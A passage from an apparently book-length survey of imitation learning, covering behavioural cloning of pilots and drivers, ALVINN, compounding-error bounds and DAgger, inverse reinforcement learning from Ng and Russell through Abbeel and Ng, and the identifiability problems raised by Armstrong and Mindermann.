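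The trees had no links to one another, but they could work together through their effects on the aircraft. In a simplified pair of rules for the left turn, the rollers bank the aircraft until its wings are 8 degrees from level. The elevator rule starts to pull the nose up once the bank passes 2 degrees, and pulls harder beyond 10 degrees. Together, the two rules produce a coordinated turn.

The finished autopilot flew the whole plan very smoothly, an instance of what Michie's group had called the clean-up effect. However, the researchers had written the plan themselves. They divided the flight into seven stages and wrote the code that decided when one stage had ended and the next should begin. The trees built from the recordings supplied only the movements of the controls.

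### The reversed thrust rule

One of the thrust rules in *Learning to Fly* called for full thrust when the aircraft was flying fast. This reverses cause and effect, as the aircraft was fast because the pilot had applied full thrust. C4.5 selects facts about the situation that predict the pilot's control setting, and high speed predicts full thrust very well.

The same thing could happen with a car. In a recording of motorway driving, the accelerator is usually further down when the car is going fast, so a policy of pressing harder at high speed would match the recording closely. But a car following this policy from a standstill would never move off. In an aircraft, such a rule could work while the flight resembled the recorded ones. If the aircraft unexpectedly lost speed, the rule would not increase thrust when it was most needed.

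The way the simulator recorded thrust may have encouraged the mistake. Pilots raised the thrust in fixed steps by pressing a key, and the simulator recorded each step separately. By the time a pilot reached full thrust, the earlier steps could already have made the aircraft faster. Pairing each action with an earlier situation would reduce this effect but not remove it. A learning apprentice with even a crude theory of flight would have been more likely to avoid the rule, because it could not have proved that a fast aircraft needs full thrust.

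### Why good pilots were bad teachers

Sammut and colleagues also found that skilled pilots make poor teachers for a cloning program because they rarely show how to recover from a large deviation. They correct deviations while they are still small, so thirty good flights of one plan produce thirty similar recordings. The clone flies less exactly and eventually strays further from the path than the pilot did, into situations for which it has no examples.

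Interviews fail when specialists cannot explain their skill. In cloning, the problem is that skilled pilots make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. A clumsier pilot would show more recoveries, but would also give the program more bad flying to copy. Researchers can instead disturb the controls or the aircraft while a good pilot is flying, so that the pilot has to correct for the disturbance. Bain and Sammut report that training with this kind of noise makes a clone more robust, but only to some extent.

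### The brittleness of the clones

By the time of Bratko's review, researchers had successfully cloned the skills of people balancing poles, flying simulated Cessna and F-16 aircraft, operating cranes, and controlling machines that cut metal with electric sparks. Bratko nevertheless lists three recurring problems. The methods did not reliably produce a working clone from a given recording, the clones often performed poorly when the task changed, and their rules gave only limited insight into the operator's strategy. Bain and Sammut agree that the rule sets were often large and hard to understand, and add that a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside its training data.

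In the mid-1990s Rui Camacho and Michie published a correction to their own report on cloning pilots of a simulated F-16, saying the report was potentially misleading because of what it omitted. Omissions are especially important in this field because the methods were so unreliable. One smooth flight proves that a working clone exists, but readers also need to know how many attempts failed and how much conditions could change before the clone crashed.

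Even a successful clone could behave differently from the person it copied. In one of Bratko's experiments, a student recorded two deliberately clear ten-second demonstrations of pole balancing. A learning program used them to produce several controllers that balanced the pole. The student typically pushed in one direction for five to eight samples in a row, but the controller that Bratko examined in detail reversed direction about five times as often. Its method was closer to the engineers' formula than to the student's technique.

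Bratko attributed this to the program having too little of the information the student was using. Cloning programs treated a recording as an unordered collection of situations and actions, as if each action depended only on the current situation. People also respond to what has just happened and to their current goal, which the recording doesn't include. A pilot flying level may intend to turn or to go straight on, and the instruments can read the same in both cases. *Learning to Fly* avoided much of this problem by giving the learning program the stage of the flight each record came from.

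Later researchers tried to separate the goal from the actions that achieve it. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, Suc and Bratko (2000) had a program separately learn the path the operator steered the system along and how the system responds to its controls. A controller with both can work out how to return to the path from a place the operator never visited. Suc and Bratko report that this usually worked better than learning the actions directly.

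Bain and Sammut describe another approach, by Stirling (1995), which went back to asking the operator for some information. The operator rated how directly each control affected each goal, from 0 to 1. A rough rating like this is much easier to give than a rule for moving the controls. Suppose controls A, D and F affected a goal with strengths of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The program would normally use A, and could switch to D if A failed. Stirling's program generated plans for many combinations of deviations and broken controls, then compressed them into decision trees. It controlled a simulated steel-rolling mill and the aircraft simulation from *Learning to Fly*.

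### ALVINN and the images of a car off course

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon had encountered the shortage of recoveries before *Learning to Fly*, while working with a real vehicle. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab. A neural network has layers of simple units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass on a signal. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the correct answer.

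*ALVINN* (1988) describes Pomerleau's original network, which took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and a signal for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. These inputs fed a layer of 29 units, which fed 45 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Another output unit gave the brightness of the road for use with the next image.

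Pomerleau first trained ALVINN on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, not on a driver's actions. Each picture was paired with the steering curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. The pictures showed the road from many positions and angles, so they included examples of steering back to the centre. After 40 passes through the set, the network came within two steering units of the correct answer on about 90 per cent of new artificial pictures. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. In these limited conditions it was about as accurate as the best hand-programmed system at Carnegie Mellon, which had taken many months to develop but drove twice as fast.

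In the same paper, Pomerleau warned that a network learning from a live driver would need examples of returning to the centre of the road, as well as examples of accurate driving. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) credits him with first observing the underlying problem in imitation learning, that a learner's actions change the inputs it will face.

The artificial pictures had their own drawbacks. They took about six hours to generate, and a network trained on gentle curves became confused at a sharp one. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, therefore turned to training on a person's driving as it happened. This raised the problem of recovery, and another besides: on a long straight stretch, the network would see almost the same image over and over and forget how to take bends. The solution was to make up the missing examples from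 the real ones:

1. The program takes a camera image and notes the direction in which the person is steering.
2. It shifts the image 7 times to the left and 7 times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a metre. Points near the van move further across the image than distant ones, which keeps the perspective right.
3. For each shifted image, it changes the steering direction to allow for the van's apparent displacement.
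4. It puts the 15 images into a store of 200, replacing the 10 that the network already handles best and 5 chosen at random.
5. It trains the network once on the whole store and takes a new image.

The size of the correction follows from geometry. Suppose the van is half a metre to the right of the centre of a straight road and parallel to it. To reach the centre 7 metres ahead, as in the artificial pictures, it must follow a curve to the left with a radius of about 7² ÷ (2 × 0.5), or 49 metres. If the van is a full metre off centre, the radius is about 24.5 metres, so the turn is twice as sharp.

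About 50 rounds of training were enough, which took five minutes with a person driving at 4 miles per hour. The network could then drive on parts of the road it had not seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. These networks drove for up to half a mile, until they reached the end of the road or a difficult intersection.

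Pomerleau, rather than the driver, supplied the recoveries in this training by writing one rule for shifting the images and another for correcting the steering. Together these rules amount to a small domain theory of where a van is on a road. They were easy to write because the camera's view of the road is nearly the same when the van is off course sideways, and the right correction follows from geometry. There is no equally simple way to work out from a recording of a good landing what the pilot would have done 50 feet lower.

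The shifted images also covered only one kind of problem, a displacement of up to 1.75 metres, and did not help when the road forked. At a fork, the original ALVINN could give two very different directions, one for each branch, and swing between them. A recording of a driver taking the left branch shows how to turn left, but not that the driver's destination was on the left.

### How small errors compound

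Compounding error is the process by which a small mistake takes a learner into situations the expert never showed, where it makes more mistakes. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and at each step a learner that is still on the expert's path has a probability of 0.01 of slipping. Suppose also that it never recovers, so that every step from the slip onwards counts as an error. To be on the path after *t* steps, it must have avoided a slip *t* times in a row, which has a probability of 0.99 multiplied by itself *t* times. Therefore:

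probability of being in error at step *t* = 1 − 0.99^*t*

The probability that the learner is in error is 1 per cent at the first step, about 39 per cent at the fiftieth and about 63 per cent at the hundredth. Adding up the probabilities for all 100 steps gives an average of about 37 steps in error. If the learner instead recovers at once from every slip, the average is 100 × 0.01, or 1. If each slip leaves it in error for five steps, the average is about 5.

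All three learners would choose the expert's action 99 per cent of the time if a researcher tested them on the expert's recordings. The test presents one recorded situation after another regardless of how the learner responds, so it cannot measure what happens after a mistake, and a clone that scores very well can still crash.

If a learner never recovers from a slip, its errors grow faster than the length of the task. With a slip probability of 0.001 per step, it spends an average of 4.9 steps in error on a 100-step task and 18.8 on a 200-step task, nearly four times as many. For a learner that recovers at once, the average only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

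Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. Let *T* be the number of steps and *ε* the learner's probability of choosing a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert meets. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and *J* is the total expected cost of a performance. Then:

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²*ε*

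The probability that the learner departs from the expert's actions at some point is at most *T* × *ε*, and a departure can spoil at most *T* steps. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of *T*²*ε* on the average number of extra errors. Many tasks produce fewer. In the example with 100 steps and a slip probability of 0.01, the bound is 100 extra errors, but the average was 37. However, no bound that grows more slowly than *T*² holds for all tasks, because on some tasks the number of extra errors does grow with the square of the length.

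Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a more favourable bound, slightly generalising one from the year before:

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uTε*

Here *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road *u* is small, since a competent driver soon brings the car back to the centre. Beside a cliff it can be as large as the number of steps remaining. The symbol *ε* now means the learner's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, and training on a recording of the expert does not guarantee that this rate will be low.

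### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a way to make it low. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice about the learner's own situations:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program records the situations and actions.
2. The program trains a policy on this recording.
3. The policy performs the task, and the program records the situations it reaches, including any that result from its mistakes.
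4. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
5. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the program keeps the policy that does best in a final check.

Early policies can be so bad that they spend their time in states a better policy would never reach. DAgger therefore lets the expert control some of the steps in each round, and that share shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. In the simplest version, the expert has control only in the first round.

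Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies the more favourable bound, apart from a small constant. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to *u* × *T*. The proof relies on some technical assumptions about how the program measures error. In the proof, *ε* is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. If the type of policy is too simple to match the expert in all of them, *ε* stays high however many rounds are run.

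One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the example steering, and the policy computed its own steering as a weighted sum of the colours in a shrunken image of the screen. Ordinary cloning did not improve as the person recorded more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training and never did after 15. With SMILe, an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell that mixes policies from different rounds, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

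In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the results of each move. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed how to escape. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the planner could then label those situations, and later policies learned to escape. They travelled an average of about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300, and outperformed every other method tested.

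A third experiment, on reading handwritten words one letter at a time, showed a much smaller benefit. The program used its guess about each letter to help identify the next. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6 per cent accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5 per cent. A wrong guess doesn't change the image of the next letter, which makes up most of the next input, so errors have less opportunity to compound.

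### What DAgger requires of the expert

DAgger needs an expert to label new situations in every round. Each round of the kart experiment produced about 1,000 situations at five per second, so 20 rounds required more than an hour of steering. The Mario experiment used 5,000 situations per round. A person labelling all 20 rounds at the speed of play would have needed about five and a half hours, but the planning program could do it without tiring. *Imitation Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, adds that the learner must retrain its policy in every round, which can take a lot of computing.

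Experts may also perform worse when labelling than when doing the task themselves. A person labelling a drive moves the joystick, but the learner steers the kart, so the person cannot see the effect of one movement before making the next. Drivers in Xu and Wallis's study steered unevenly without normal visual feedback, which suggests that some experts would give poor labels for a skill they can perform well. DAgger treats every label as correct, so it would train the policy to copy these mistakes.

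Some errors, such as driving off a cliff, also cannot be corrected, whatever the expert advises afterwards. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that on some tasks a learner's shortfall grows with the square of the task's length, even if it can ask the expert what to do in every situation it visits. This fits the bound for DAgger, which is no better than cloning's when *u* is as large as *T*.

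In a game, a mistake only makes the kart fall off the track, and the game puts it back in the middle. A real car would need a safety driver who could take the wheel. If the driver intervenes early, the car stays safe but never reaches the worst situations, for which the policy has no examples.

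## Inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring what the expert is trying to achieve

A driver cannot demonstrate how to handle every situation a car might meet, but the driver's goals still apply in the ones they never demonstrated. Someone who likes to keep right and avoid collisions still wants to do so on an unfamiliar road, even though it requires different steering. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer such goals from behaviour and express them as a reward function.

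Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to their work, they preferred learning goals to learning actions mainly because a reward function is a shorter description of a task than a policy and is more likely to remain valid when conditions change. If roadworks close the right-hand lane, a clone that has learned to steer on an open road may fail completely. A program that has the driver's reward function can work out a new policy, provided that it also has a model of how the car and the traffic will respond.

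Inferring the reward function also spares the expert from writing it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) said that they could drive competently but could not confidently write a reward function for driving well.

### Many goals explain the same behaviour

A reward function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. If every drive scores zero, no drive can score higher than the recorded one, whether the driver stayed in the lane or went into a ditch. The zero function is therefore always a correct but useless solution to the inverse problem as stated so far.

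Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Their condition uses a discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward counts for 90 per cent of its value one step later and 81 per cent two steps later. For every action *a* that the expert could have taken instead, the rewards must satisfy:

(*P*_expert − *P*_*a*)(*I* − *γP*_expert)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

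*R* lists the reward for each situation, and *I* is the identity matrix. Each *P* is a table of the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, under the expert's actions or under action *a*. The part that ends in *R* gives the total discounted reward from each situation onwards under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

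If a driver on a two-lane road always moves to the right lane or stays in it, the condition only requires that the reward for the right lane be at least as high as the reward for the left. Rewards of 1 for the right lane and 0 for the left meet it, but so do 5 and 4.9, 0 and −1,000, and 0 and 0. Even a perfect recording of every drive could not show whether the driver slightly prefers the right lane or is terrified of the left.

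Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding preferences of their own. Among the reward functions that met the condition, they looked for one that made the expert's action beat the next best by a wide margin. They capped the size of the rewards, and penalised large ones so that most situations would score zero. These are sensible ways to get a usable answer, but in the two-lane case the preference for a wide margin would by itself choose the most extreme rewards allowed. The driver's behaviour gives no reason to prefer those to 0.1 and 0.

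### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform about as well as the expert without settling which reward function was the true one. They called learning from an expert "apprenticeship learning", and the term has since become attached to their method. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable facts about a situation. For a simple driving task it might be:

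reward = *w*₁ × (1 if in the right lane) + *w*₂ × (1 if in a collision)

The designers choose the features, but the weights are unknown. A feature's total is its sum over a whole drive, with later moments discounted. A drive's score is *w*₁ times its right-lane total plus *w*₂ times its collision total, so two drives with the same totals have the same score whatever the weights are.

In one example, a drive lasts three moments, with *γ* = 0.9. The expert's car starts in the right lane, and a slow car blocks that lane at the second moment. The expert overtakes it and moves back.

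| Drive | Lane at each moment | Right-lane total | Collision total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert overtakes and returns | right, middle, right | 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81 | 0 |
| The car moves over and stays there | right, middle, middle | 1 | 0 |
| The car never changes lane | right, right, right | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 | 0.9 |

The algorithm searches for a policy with the expert's totals as follows:

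1. It calculates the expert's totals from the demonstrations and starts with an arbitrary policy.
2. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The squares of the weights may add up to no more than 1.
3. If the margin is close to zero, it stops.
4. Otherwise it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, works out that policy's totals, and returns to step 2.

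Suppose the program starts with the policy of moving over and staying there. The expert has a higher right-lane total and the same collision total, so the weights that most favour the expert are 1 for the right lane and 0 for collisions. The best policy for those weights never leaves the right lane, and the car hits the slow one. The program then looks for weights under which the expert beats both policies. The best choice is about 0.466 for the right lane and −0.885 for collisions, which gives the expert 0.84 points and each of the other two policies 0.47. The best policy for these weights is to overtake and return, which matches the expert's totals, so the search ends.

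The program has not discovered the driver's real weights. Overtaking is the best policy whenever the driver gives the right lane some positive value and dislikes a collision more than that. Someone who dislikes collisions twice as much as they like the right lane would drive the same way as someone who dislikes them 100 times as much. But the program doesn't need to know the ratio to score about as well as the expert. If each of its totals is within 0.01 of the expert's, its score is also within 0.01 of the expert's for any set of weights that, ignoring their signs, add up to no more than 1.

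This guarantee holds even if the expert is not optimal. Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the expert was trying to score well, and the learner should do about as well or as badly as the expert did. But the features must capture what the expert cares about. If the driver also cares about a passenger's comfort and no feature measures it, the learner can match every feature total and still give a rough ride. Abbeel and Ng proved that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features miss.

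A program can also match the expert's totals while driving differently from the expert. It ends with a collection of policies and may need to mix them to match the expert. If an expert spends half of every drive in each lane, a program that tosses a coin before each drive to choose a lane, then stays in it, has the same lane totals on average. Abbeel and Ng suggested that the designer could instead inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one.

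They proved that the search finishes after a limited number of rounds and calculated how many demonstrations would be enough. That number depends on how many features there are, not how many situations, which is encouraging for large tasks, but it can still be high. With 15 features, by their formula, about 19,000 demonstrations are enough to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, a score that falls short of the expert's by no more than a tenth of the highest possible total. This is a worst-case figure, and their own driving experiment used a single demonstration.

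### Five ways to drive

In that experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at 25 metres per second on a three-lane highway, faster than all the other traffic, and could go off the road on either side. Fifteen features described the car's position and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. The "nice" style meant avoiding collisions above all and favouring the right lane. The "nasty" style meant hitting as many cars as possible. A third meant staying in the middle lane and ignoring all other cars, and the other two were variations on driving in the right lane.

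Abbeel and Ng report that the learner reproduced the character of every driving style. On a scale where 1 means being in a collision all the time, the nasty demonstrator scored 0.117 and the learner 0.133. The match was looser for lanes, with the nasty demonstrator spending 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32 per cent. The inferred weights mostly made sense, although the theory does not guarantee that they will. Collisions had a weight of −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one. For the driver who ignored other cars, collisions had a weight of 0.009 and being in the middle lane had a weight of 0.813. That driver did hit cars, but under the inferred weights the collisions were a side effect of staying in the lane rather than a goal.

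Abbeel and Ng could not score the results against a true reward because nobody had written one down for any of the styles. A person also chose the final policy by inspection after 30 rounds, so the success depended partly on human judgment. The method learned to crash as readily as to avoid crashing. Like CAP, the calendar assistant, it had no independent standard for telling a bad expert from a good one.

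A second experiment, in which performance could be measured, placed the learner on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where each attempted move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The grid was divided into 64 square regions, of which about one in ten carried a reward. The learner approached the expert's score with only a few demonstrations from an optimal expert, while the other methods needed far more. But those methods were weak. One copied the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited and moved at random everywhere else. Two others followed a single rule throughout each region, which was too crude to match the expert however much data they had. The learner also started with a model of how moves worked and the regions' boundaries, so it only had to work out which regions were valuable.

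Abbeel and Ng cited *Learning to Fly* and Pomerleau's ALVINN as earlier attempts to copy an expert directly. They cited none of the learning apprentices of the 1980s, even though they called their own method "apprenticeship learning". The two approaches have little mathematics in common, but both needed people to supply knowledge beforehand. LEAP could learn from one circuit because it had the laws of logic, and Abbeel and Ng's learner could learn from one drive because it had a list of features and a simulator.

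### Experts who make mistakes

A real driver may take the quick route to work on nine days and a slower one on the tenth. If the program assumes that every choice was optimal, the only reward functions that fit are those that score the two routes equally, and the driver's clear preference disappears. The usual solution is to assume a noisy-rational expert, who picks better actions more often but sometimes picks worse ones. Researchers also call this model Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability of an action as:

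probability of action *a* = e^(*β* × value of *a*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all the available actions

The value of an action is the total discounted reward that follows if the expert takes it and then acts optimally. *β* sets how reliable the expert is. Suppose three actions have values of 2, 1 and 0. With *β* = 1, the expert picks them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. With *β* = 3, the best action's share rises to 95 per cent, and with *β* = 0 the expert chooses at random. The same rule can be used to infer values from choices. If a driver chooses one route nine times as often as another, the driver must value it about 2.2 points more if *β* is 1, since e^2.2 is roughly 9, but 1.1 points more if *β* is 2. The choices alone therefore don't show whether the driver is careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones.

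Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar formula to whole routes. They began with the looseness in Abbeel and Ng's method, where many different mixtures of policies can match the expert's totals. From all the ways of assigning probabilities to routes that match those totals, they chose the one that is otherwise as even as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" means here. When the outcome of each action is certain, this leads to:

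probability of a route = e^(score of the route) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all routes

The program fits the weights by comparing the expert's totals with those the model predicts. If taxi drivers cover more motorway miles than predicted, it raises the weight on motorway miles. It keeps adjusting the weights until the totals agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds.

Scoring whole routes instead of single turnings can change how probable each route is. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a first turning. A model that assigns probabilities one turning at a time gives the lone route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a third. The turn-by-turn model can also make the best route less probable than a worse one because the best route passes more junctions.

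Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on real driving. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and used a map with over 300,000 road segments. The features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the program predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, its predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent, and the turn-by-turn model gave 77.7 per cent at best.

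The gain over the fastest route is good evidence that taxi drivers care about more than time and that a program can learn some of what they care about. The gain over the turn-by-turn model was statistically significant but small. Both figures measure how well the program predicted the drivers' routes, not whether those routes were good. If most taxi drivers wrongly believed that a certain bridge was quick, the program would have learned to recommend it.

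### Flying better than the pilot

When an expert makes different mistakes each time, several demonstrations together can reveal more about what the expert intended than the best single one. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) used this idea in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* to teach a radio-controlled helicopter to perform aerobatics. They estimated the path the pilot had intended to fly, then wrote the reward function themselves rather than inferring it, with penalties for straying from that path and the accompanying control movements.

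Writing such a path by hand is very difficult because the helicopter must be physically able to follow it. The researchers repeatedly failed, for example, to specify a tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Averaging the pilot's flights moment by moment would not work either. The pilot flies some parts faster on one attempt than on another, so the average would mix different stages of the manoeuvre and might break the laws of motion.

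Coates and colleagues treated each recording as a distorted copy of a single hidden flight. The pilot ran ahead or fell behind, drifted slowly out of position and made random errors. The program worked out the hidden flight by repeating three steps:

1. It stretched or compressed the time in each recording to line up the same stages of the manoeuvre.
2. It estimated the path that best explained all the recordings and roughly obeyed a model of how the helicopter moves.
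3. It revised its estimates of how large the various errors were.

The program also accepted advice from pilots, who know that a good flip stays in one place even if they cannot quite manage it. The researchers added this rule as further evidence about the intended path, alongside recordings of the movements that nobody could put into words.

Once the recordings were lined up, the program also used them to correct its model of the helicopter at each stage of the manoeuvre. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) explains that the general model left out the air that the helicopter stirs up, and that in violent manoeuvres its predictions of vertical acceleration could be wrong by as much as three times the acceleration due to gravity. The same errors recurred at the same stage of each flight, so the program could learn them without a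 theory of the airflow.

The researchers reported that teaching a new manoeuvre took less than an hour. The pilot flew it about ten times, and they kept the best five or so. The helicopter flew the tic-toc successfully on its first try. In rolls on the spot, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the group's earlier controller, which used a path written by hand. In its first complete airshow, its typical distance from the intended path was 3.29 metres, which fell to 1.75 metres after the program refined its model with data from its own flights. The helicopter also landed safely in all 25 attempts with its engine disabled, although for the crucial slowing-down stage the researchers used a slowed version of the pilot's best demonstration.

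Coates and colleagues state that the controller flew as well as the pilot and often better. The evidence for this is less exact than for the other results, because the figures in metres compare the controller with an earlier one or with its own target path, not with the pilot. Abbeel and colleagues do compare it with the pilot, using plots in which the automatic flights follow the target more consistently than his demonstrations do. They add that the pilot agreed that the controller had outflown him. His agreement is persuasive, particularly since few other people can judge these manoeuvres, but it is weaker evidence than a blind comparison by independent judges.

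The improvement is a clearer case of the clean-up effect than the clones' smooth flying, because its cause is known. Suppose five flights each miss the intended position by about 2 metres in unrelated directions. Their average misses by about 2 ÷ √5, or 0.9 metres. If the pilot instead drifts 2 metres north on every flight, the average is off by the same amount, and the program will use that as the intended position. The advice to stay in one place corrects this, but only because somebody already knew the drift was a mistake.

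### Goals and biases

If an expert makes the same error every time, a program watching them cannot distinguish it from something they intended. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this difficulty into a general objection to inferring goals from behaviour. They divided a person into a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and includes all the person's skill, habits and biases. The program observes only the actions that the two produce together.

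A driver who cuts corners may want to save time, or may want to stay in the lane but misjudge bends, and the steering can be exactly the same on every road. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this holds for any goal at all: for every reward function and every pattern of behaviour, some planner connects them. Three of the possible explanations are absurd but fit any behaviour perfectly:

- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do in each situation, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
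- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The person has no goals and would behave in the same way whatever the rewards were.

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists normally prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that the principle favours the wrong answers. Once a program describes what the person does, each absurd explanation needs only a few more lines. A realistic explanation needs a longer program because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, one experiment they mention found that thinking about an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for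 wine.

Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we start with the correct reward function and planner, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it acts, the behaviour is unchanged and the description is barely longer. A machine that accepted this version and tried to help would pursue the opposite of what the person wanted.

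More data cannot solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without some assumption about how rational the person is, any policy the machine adopts would lose at least half as much as the largest possible loss under at least one reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

The absurd explanations are provably close to the simplest available if the programming language is a reasonable one, though Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. They conjecture that a realistic explanation must be more complicated, citing evidence that judgments about rationality differ between cultures, between people, and even within one person from one occasion to the next. The conjecture is plausible, but the objection doesn't depend on it entirely. The reversed goal is about as simple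 as the correct one in any case, so a preference for simplicity wouldn't be enough to choose between them.

### Replies to the objection

Much of this may not matter to someone who only wants a machine to do a job. Abbeel and Ng's learner matches the expert's totals, so it scores about as well as the expert under the true reward function, whatever that function is and however biased the expert was, though it also inherits the effects of the bias. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly distinguish imitating a performance from learning what a person really values. An engineer who wants to imitate a performance can accept a false reward function if the resulting policy works, and can test the policy to find out. Learning what a person values requires the right reward function, and there is no comparable way to test whether it is right.

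Another reply is to watch the expert in more varied conditions. In the three-moment drive, overtaking showed only that the driver disliked a collision more than they liked the right lane. Suppose the slow car usually pulls over, so that staying in the right lane carries only a 20 per cent risk of collision. A driver who still overtakes must dislike collisions more than five times as much as they like the lane. An observer could find the ratio quite precisely by varying the risk. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a general result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If the expert's choices include a known form of randomness, demonstrations with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, are enough to recover the reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward.

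This solves the ambiguity that Ng and Russell faced but not the one that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The calculation about the slow car assumes that the driver judges the risk correctly. Suppose a driver dislikes collisions only twice as much as they like the lane. If they mistake a 20 per cent risk for a 60 per cent one, they will still overtake, and the observer will overestimate how much they dislike collisions. Varying the road cannot reveal the driver's mistake without some other evidence of what the driver believes.

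A more cautious approach is to estimate the whole set of reward functions compatible with the demonstrations, rather than choose one. Lazzati and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, developed efficient algorithms for doing this with a fixed collection of demonstrations. The designer can then see how much the demonstrations leave undetermined, and does not mistake one compatible reward function for the expert's actual goal. The set still depends on an assumption about how the expert's behaviour relates to the reward.

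### When the model of the expert is wrong

Every practical method makes such an assumption, and no simple assumption describes people exactly. Skalse and Abate therefore asked how wrong a model of the expert can be before it leads to a faulty conclusion. They counted a conclusion as sound if the inferred reward function had the same best policies as the true one or, under a stricter test, ranked all policies in the same order.

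The assumption that the expert is always optimal tolerates no error of this kind, but the noisy-rational model tolerates much more. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the exact condition for inferring the right best policies: the expert must take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The formula for the other probabilities can be completely wrong. Suppose three actions have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and the expert picks them 50, 10 and 40 per cent of the time. A program that assumes noisy rationality will wrongly rank the worst action above the middle one, but it will still identify the best.

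Under the stricter test, the noisy-rational model tolerates a wrong value of *β* but few other errors. In the example, this matters if the best action later becomes unavailable, because a program with the wrong ranking will then choose the worst of the three actions. Inferring a goal was attractive mainly because the goal would carry over to new conditions, but a slightly wrong goal does the most damage in those conditions.

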